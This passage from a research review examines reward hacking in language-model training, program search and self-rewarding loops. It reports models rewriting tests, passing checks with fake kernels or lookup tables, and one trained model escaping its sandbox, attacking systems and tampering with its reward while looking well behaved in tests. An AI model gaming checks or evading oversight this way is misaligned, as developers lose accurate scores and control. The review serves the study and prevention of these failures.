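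$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The software in this study calculated the standard deviation slightly differently, which multiplies the advantage by √(7/8) for groups of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

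Rejected exploits also count, because their advantage is negative. If a judge accepts an exploit with probability f, the exploit's average advantage is

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is about 1.0 when q is 20% and −0.06 when q is 64%. Training therefore strongly favours the exploit on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones, where an honest attempt is more likely to pass. Weighting each exploit's starting frequency by this average separated learned from unlearned exploits even better than exposure did.

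Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of exploits on both hard and easy problems, so they weren't more lenient on hard ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different collections, which may have contributed to the result. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't remove the effect, because an accepted answer's advantage would then be 1 − q, which is still larger on hard problems (about 0.8) than on easy ones (about 0.36).

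The problems that most need a wider search are therefore also the ones where an accepted exploit counts most. The experiments always drew eight answers at a temperature of 1, so any conclusion about wider search is an inference. Raising the temperature should directly increase training's exposure to rare exploits, if the judge still accepts them.

Drawing more samples doesn't change how often the model produces an exploit, but it can still strengthen its effect on training. Suppose a fraction e of a model's answers are accepted exploits and it never solves the problem. A group of N answers then includes an accepted exploit with a probability of about Ne. A lone accepted answer has an advantage of √(N−1), and the update averages over all N answers. The expected effect is therefore about

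$$Ne\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{N}=e\sqrt{N-1}$$

as long as groups rarely contain two accepted answers. Going from 8 samples to 512 makes this about 8.5 times larger. The same calculation applies to a rare correct answer. Larger groups thus amplify rare discoveries of both kinds, and which kind benefits more depends on how often the model produces each and how often the verifier accepts it.

### Exploits learned from contaminated data

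A model can learn exploits by accident before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a small programming task with two files. One file holds the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and the other holds the test. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and a separate check of the arithmetic shows whether the model actually solved the puzzle.

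Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions, fewer than 200, were exploits. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test. This is a common way to filter training data, but it can't remove solutions that pass by rewriting the test.

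The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but within a few hundred steps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were cheating in 80% to 90% of their answers. Exposure may explain the increase. A rewritten test always passes, so this exploit's exposure equals the rate at which the model tries it, and a few examples were enough to raise that rate. However, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

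Fine-tuning changed more than the models' tendency to cheat, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploits. A second experiment isolated it in three small models by keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples and replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of them with exploits. All three models cheated earlier when the share of exploits was larger. In Qwen2.5-3B, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 80% with every share, so the share affected only how soon that happened.

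The models also seem to have learned how to cheat from the examples. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

### How exploits displace correct answers

A verifier that accepts both a correct answer and an exploit gives them the same reward, but training doesn't keep them in balance. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a model has separate parameters for each problem. If two accepted answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and V is the total probability of all accepted answers, then

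$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\;\propto\;(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

When the verifier rewards two answers equally, training widens the lead of the more common one until nearly every answer passes. If an exploit starts at 20% and the correct answer at 10%, the exploit's lead grows.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports an extreme version of this in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned full reward. The model was first fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

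In simulations with a simpler model, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on what share of the accepted answers were exploits at the start. Correctness kept improving when the share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. An exploit that starts as a minority of accepted answers can therefore catch up with correct answers when problems share parameters, because an update that favours correct answers can favour exploits even more.

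They also proved that the record of a training run can't, in general, show whether a model is exploiting its verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be the same whichever one it was. So no method that uses only this record, including a penalty on distance from the base model, can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers. A method can still work in practice if its assumptions about exploits are right, but a guarantee requires another source of information about correctness.

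One such source is an audit, in which a trusted checker labels some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used these labels to lower the probability of known exploits. They first removed the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that the probability lost by exploits went to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. However, the exploit in this task was always the same simple trick, and real exploits may be harder to cover with a sample.

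### Random and systematic errors

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a very unreliable verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they inverted all the results for some groups of answers. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are rough; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

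The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. Inverting all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value. At 20%, the model still gets 60% of the correct signal on average, in the right direction. Errors in individual answers did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted 10% of answers individually, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they corrupted whole groups.

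They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong answer kept earning rewards that the model could exploit. When they replaced the corrupted tests with language models as judges, whose errors do follow patterns, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, but they suggest that tolerance of random errors is a poor guide to how a real judge will perform.

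*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors by training two models on arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the verifier systematically rejected some correct answers. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay, because one model learned to answer in Chinese.

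Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word but still did most of its arithmetic correctly, and its real performance levelled off below that of a model trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

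Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well answers containing the trigger scored under a correct verifier before training. Common triggers that usually came with worse answers led to collapse, while those that came with better answers led to a plateau. Rare triggers that came with worse answers usually faded. How often the trigger appears thus helps predict whether a model will learn an exploit, and the behaviour that comes with the exploit helps predict how much damage it will do.

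A verifier with a lower overall error rate could even do more harm. Compared with a verifier that accepted any number close to the right answer, one that accepted close numbers only on one side of it let through fewer wrong answers but did more harm. The one-sided errors probably taught the model to consistently guess too high or too low. Using a correct verifier on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse took a correct verifier on every second step.

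A verifier's errors can also be systematic without being easy to exploit. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that always accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate stayed the same. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. After training, this fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all 64 shared one. With GRPO, it fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second.

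This happens because the problems share the network's weights. If the verifier accepts "37" on every problem, each acceptance makes that answer more likely on all the others, but if it accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on 63 others, the rejections make it less likely on all of them, including the one where it is accepted. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer made a difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

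This matters for developers who can't fix every flaw. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from a verifier. Removing one wrong answer shared by all the problems gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered wrong answers gave 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The proxy reward stayed above 97% in every case, so developers couldn't have used it to tell which repair was better.

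Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why studies of real language models disagree. Rewriting a test file works on every problem, while an incorrect program that happens to pass incomplete tests usually works on only one. Nobody has measured this in a large model. In the tiny network, whether scattered errors faded or grew depended on the learning rate.

### What a stronger judge can fix

For medical or scientific questions, developers often write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and ask a language model to judge which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the model had just started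 earning credit for and counted the credits that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

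Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten. That rate greatly understated the problem, because by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the criteria the model newly appeared to meet were wrongly credited. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

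Even the strong judge couldn't make up for a flawed rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A better verifier makes fewer mistakes for training to exploit, but training can still exploit whatever the criteria leave out or get wrong.

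Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured the difference between the model's answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The proof by Moya and colleagues shows that no signal like this can be a guarantee, but such signals may still help a developer decide when to stop and check.

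### Wider effects of learned exploits

Learning to exploit rewards sometimes changes a model's behaviour outside the training tasks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned exploits in its own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Most of their models learned the exploits, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and much of the increase came from a single test. A stronger penalty on KL divergence from the starting model didn't reliably prevent exploitation, and in one 32-billion-parameter model it made the written reasoning less likely to mention the exploit.

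A larger experiment at Anthropic had more serious results. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems to obtain answers, and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks. In tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaviour, the trained model appeared well behaved, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the change.

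## What do long searches over programs find?

A loop can discover and spread exploits without changing the model's weights. In *evolutionary program search*, a language model rewrites programs, a verifier runs and scores each new version, and the best-scoring programs become the parents of later versions. The weights can stay fixed while progress accumulates in the saved programs. By contrast, training on outputs stores what a loop finds in the weights, and evolution strategies vary the weights directly.

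### How small edits add up

The model would readily write each edit when shown the parent program, but many edits in a row can produce a program that it would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a program needs 40 improvements, and one edit in 20 makes the next one. A search that saves every improvement needs about 800 edits. Without selection, the model would make all 40 in a row about once in 10^52 attempts.

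Under the best-of-N formula, keeping the best of 800 samples stays within 5.7 nats of ordinary sampling. If a search instead divides the 800 attempts into 40 rounds and keeps the best of 20 edits in each, every round can add up to 2.0 nats. The final program can then be up to about 82 nats from where 40 unselected edits would have led.

### What AlphaEvolve discovered

AlphaEvolve, a program search system from Google DeepMind, starts from a description of the problem, a simple program and a scoring function. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

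The long searches mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object instead of programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that searches through millions of candidates with little compute. Programs that explore broadly tend to do best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do best later.

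In another mode, AlphaEvolve looked for a general rule. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found constructions slightly smaller than the best known ones, and they worked for infinitely many primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that one of the constructions was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that Lean could check.

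The results depended heavily on what the users supplied. On a related problem in a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, and it immediately found sets that came within a constant factor of that. Scores that rewarded near misses also helped. When the goal was to make cylinders touch, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting contacts. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new one.

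### Is the evolution necessary?

Some of these gains might come from sampling many programs, whether or not they build on each other. Researchers usually test this by comparing evolution with the same number of independent samples. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that this comparison favours evolution. In their runs, each edit used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, because the prompt for an edit contains the parent program and part of the search's history.

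Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same number of tokens for each. In 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher, and in one of those the two were indistinguishable. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. That problem asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. They attribute the larger gain to the task, where editing a good program keeps improving the score for a long time.

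These margins probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison stopped about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs, when the pool of independent samples ran out. By then sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. The main comparison used one small model, GPT-5 mini, though a second model showed the same split on the two mathematical tasks. So a designer has reason to try independent sampling first, and to run a long search only when the task benefits from it.

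Using more tokens on each candidate can also work better than generating more candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave two systems 40 million tokens each to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. One system called the model once per program, produced about 1,500 programs and reached 2.541. The other used an agent that could test and debug its work before submitting it, produced about 450 programs and reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634. The systems also differed in other ways, and each setting had only two runs.

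### Loopholes in the verifier

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a scoring program can check this only at a finite number of points. A search can then find functions that are positive at those points and negative between them.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe exploits as a frequent failure, and one user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring function, but its programs can return something the function wasn't written to handle. Another user reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what the list's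 length meant.

Before each experiment, a second AI agent checked the set-up for known kinds of exploit. This caught common problems, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. The mathematicians learned to run short experiments first, look at the objects the programs produced, fix the scoring and start again before committing to a search lasting several days.

A well-known failure involved GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on graphics chips. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used evolutionary search to make kernels faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median of 1.52 times and a few of 50 times or more. Within days, outside analysts failed to confirm these figures. The company admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in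 the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such an exploit works on KernelBench, the set of tasks Sakana used. The verifier reads a kernel's output from the same region of memory as the correct answer, so a kernel that calculates nothing can pass and run extremely fast. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues released a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a stricter benchmark. The study includes examples of kernels that pass the original checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

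### Do longer searches exploit more?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more search helps or hurts when agents write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and a set of tests that each cover one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test would need both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure exploitation as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

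The study compared three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. Linear keeps revising a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but large gaps remained between their visible and held-out results under every strategy. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points across the three strategies. OpenAI's Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. The open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

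More search steps didn't close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed roughly level under Autoresearch. The gap at the 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs, stayed high throughout and often grew.

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. AIDE found a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

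Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts didn't share information. The software can also improve while the gap grows. If the visible score rises from 50% to 95% while the held-out score rises from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 35. *SpecBench* therefore shows that visible scores become misleading in long searches, but it doesn't show that most of the extra gap comes from cheating.

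An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix to the paper, gave a more striking result. Three models spent up to 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels. The visible score was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. An attempt counted as exploitation if the visible score improved and the hidden score didn't. The exploitation rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

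The earlier version measures whether a speedup has any benefit in real use, while *SpecBench* measures how many combinations of features a new program handles. The earlier measure also counts some failures that don't involve cheating, since a kernel may really be faster by itself and still make no difference to a whole network. A task with no visible speedup can't count as exploitation, so the rate can rise simply because more kernels get faster. Both versions suggest that extra steps improve the visible score more reliably than the real one, but the 57.8% isn't an estimate of how often long searches end in cheating.

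### How one exploit takes over

Under GRPO, an exploit had to be rewarded hundreds of times before it spread quickly. In program search, one success can be enough, because the search saves the program and builds on it. An exploit's exposure determines how soon that first success is likely. If one program in 10,000 is an accepted exploit, a run of 8,000 programs has a 55% chance of producing at least one. Most edits to that program will leave the exploit in place, so its descendants contain it far more often than new programs do.

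This can happen quickly with the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used. Their system divides its programs among five "islands", each holding at most five programs, to keep the search varied. It picks a parent from an island's top fifth 70% of the time. A full island's top fifth is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. After every 50 programs, the system copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. If each island's best program goes to both neighbours, an exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying.

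If an exploit scores higher than any valid program can, valid programs can't regain the lead in the search. In the circle-packing runs with no check for exploits, the stronger model's best recorded score was over 10 billion, while the best real packing scored about 2.636. Oved and colleagues found a similar problem in a task of scheduling 300 transactions. One program scheduled only three of them, and the verifier accepted it. This made one evolutionary method look five times as good as independent sampling. After they removed such programs, its advantage was 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

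### Checking programs before they become parents

Removing exploits at the end of a search gives an accurate final score, but by then most of the search may have gone into improving them. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore had a separate agent read each new program after scoring and decide whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Programs that failed this check couldn't become parents.

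With GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two models, the check rejected 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another. With a cheaper model, it rejected none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more and so need more checking. But Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps on *SpecBench* for weaker models. These findings can both be true, because most of the *SpecBench* gap comes from unfinished work rather than tricks. Still, Ishibashi and colleagues compared only two models on one task, which is weak evidence for a trend.

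The benefit of the check is also uncertain. It used about 30% more tokens per program, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The best valid packing was the same with and without the check in one setting, and slightly worse with the check in the other. The exploits in this task were easy to recognize afterwards, since no real packing scores above 3. A check before selection should matter more when an exploit's score looks plausible.

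The effect of checking for exploits probably also depends on who checks and how the results are used. In the earlier version of *SpecBench*, the model reviewed its own search for exploits, and its conclusions were added to later prompts. Exploits could still be chosen as parents for new programs. When the model reviewed its search after every new best score, exploitation fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

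A simple measurement can sometimes replace a judge. Counting the scheduled transactions exposes the program that skipped 297 of them. But it's hard to know in advance what to measure. In another of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to plan cheap data transfers over a network. Some delivered all the data but lowered the calculated cost by giving the verifier false information about the network. The researchers caught these programs only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

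### Selecting on hidden scores

A search can also choose its parents by a score that the program-writing agent never sees. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two nested loops to do this. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs using visible scores. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the new version replaces the old one only if its programs do better on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so a new version can't win by searching for longer.

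Over eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from this lineage on GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used for selection. The first agent exploited the visible score in 55% of cases, a later one in 39%, and the last in 32%. An agent that engineers had developed over two years did so in 39%.

This is consistent with the finding that exploitation can grow during a long search, because the lineage changed how the agent searches, while *SpecBench* and its earlier version tracked given agents over more steps. The last agent in the lineage maintains several approaches instead of always extending the highest-scoring program. Its prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will decide the final score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalize.

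Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which changes reduced exploitation. They also had no comparison lineage selected on visible scores, so the hidden scores may not have caused the fall from 55% to 32%. With only 38 test cases, that fall is nine fewer exploits.

Hidden scores can also become less reliable over many rounds, because the agent that rewrites the code sees the hidden score of every earlier version and could start to overfit to it. There was little sign of this after 99 rewrites. On four other benchmarks that had not influenced the selection, the last agent matched or beat the one engineers had built.

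## Why do self-play and self-rewarding loops collapse?

Most of the loops described so far relied on something outside the model, such as a test program or a separate judge, to score its answers. A self-rewarding loop derives the score from the model's own answers, and in self-play the model also writes the problems. In many of these loops, the model improves for a while and then declines, sometimes to below its starting performance.

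Researchers use "collapse" for at least three failures. A model that trains on its own unfiltered outputs loses variety. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can settle on wrong answers. A model that writes its own problems can gradually start repeating the same problem or writing problems that make no sense.

### Copies of copies

The oldest of these findings concerns models that only imitate the outputs of earlier models. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that such training gradually removes the rare parts of a distribution. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns only from 100 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains that answer. If none does, a successor that copies those outputs exactly will never give it, and neither will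 any later model in the chain.

The same thing happens with a bell curve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an analysis in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, and the variance shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per generation and the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so about 37% is left after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

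Later studies found that the outcome depends heavily on whether each generation's data replaces the old data or adds to it. In a linear regression model, keeping all earlier data, including the original human data, stops the error from growing without limit. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that a loop may need fresh real data every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

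*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that these studies mostly assumed that nobody filters the generated data. But according to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), models trained on a verified subset of generated data can do much better than models trained on all of it, and sometimes better than models trained on the full human-written set. A filter adds information that the model's samples don't contain. However, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that selecting by a narrow criterion removes variety.

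Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) say in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that it is an open question how much of this carries over to reinforcement learning, which doesn't train a model to imitate everything it writes. The collapse they found has a different cause.

### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on maths problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the label, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1. This is called a *majority-vote* or *self-consistency* reward.

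Training a model on the answer that wins a vote among its own samples works when the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the vote will nearly always pick the right answer, and training will make that answer more common. But if it is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, the vote will usually pick the mistake, and training will reinforce it.

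Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the real answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems named DAPO, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Its reward and its KL divergence from the base model jumped at about the same time as its test accuracy fell.

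By then, the model was responding to nearly every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote.

Three changes helped. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which Shafayat and colleagues could find using correct answers for 1% of the problems. They also tried taking the votes once, from the base model, and keeping those labels fixed. This reached similar accuracy without the collapse, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers. Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model was still improving after three passes through this data, and it reached about the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on the full set. They could identify the easy problems without knowing the correct answers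 by choosing those where the model's answers agreed most often.

### When confidence tracks correctness

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence can only sharpen what it already prefers. Suppose the majority answer to a problem has probability p, and each round maximizes the majority-vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The best possible result of the round is

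$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With β = 1, the formula raises an answer that starts at 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not the answer is right. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way.

He et al. trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In two it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one it switched from right to wrong.

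This explains why a loop stops improving, but it doesn't fully explain a crash. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, as the proof assumes, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. For a model to end up giving one answer to everything, the majority answers have to change. They can change because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a habit rewarded on one problem spreads to the others, like the shared wrong answers in the verifier-error experiments.

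The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps and found that it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems drifted about half as far from the base model as the one trained on 512. Even when the majority answers to the 32 problems were almost all wrong, training improved the model's scores on a separate maths competition. Wrong labels on a few problems seem to do little damage unless they teach the model a shortcut that works on any problem.

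He et al. tried five kinds of confidence reward and tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. On large datasets, nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable runs lasted about 1,000 steps. Some rewards led to very short answers, and others to answers padded with repeated tokens.

The time to collapse varied widely between models. OLMo-2-7B collapsed after 34 steps, and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. OLMo gained 0.4 percentage points and Qwen gained 17.1. The comparison covers only seven models, but it suggests that the time to collapse measures how well a model's confidence tracks correctness before training.

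A self-rewarding loop doesn't have to reward agreement. On the Countdown puzzle, where checking a sum is much easier than finding one, He and colleagues had the model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the model began to exploit these judgements and they became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered. The real success rate rose throughout.

### Seven versions of one loop

Self-play adds a second way to fail, because the model also chooses what to practise on. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks. They used one 4-billion-parameter model as both the *proposer*, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and the *solver*, which had to predict what the program would print.

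They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** A *grounded* solver earned reward for matching the program's real output. An *intrinsic* solver earned reward for agreeing with its other attempts, so an answer that 12 of 16 attempts shared was worth 0.75.
- **The proposer's reward.** Proposers earned more for tasks on which the solver did badly. A grounded proposer's reward depended on the real output, and an intrinsic proposer's on the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
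- **The task filter.** With the filter on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, anything in the right format got in.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns a single whole number and returns the same number each time it runs. The table gives final accuracy on test problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the tiny language.

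| Filter | Proposer | Solver | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

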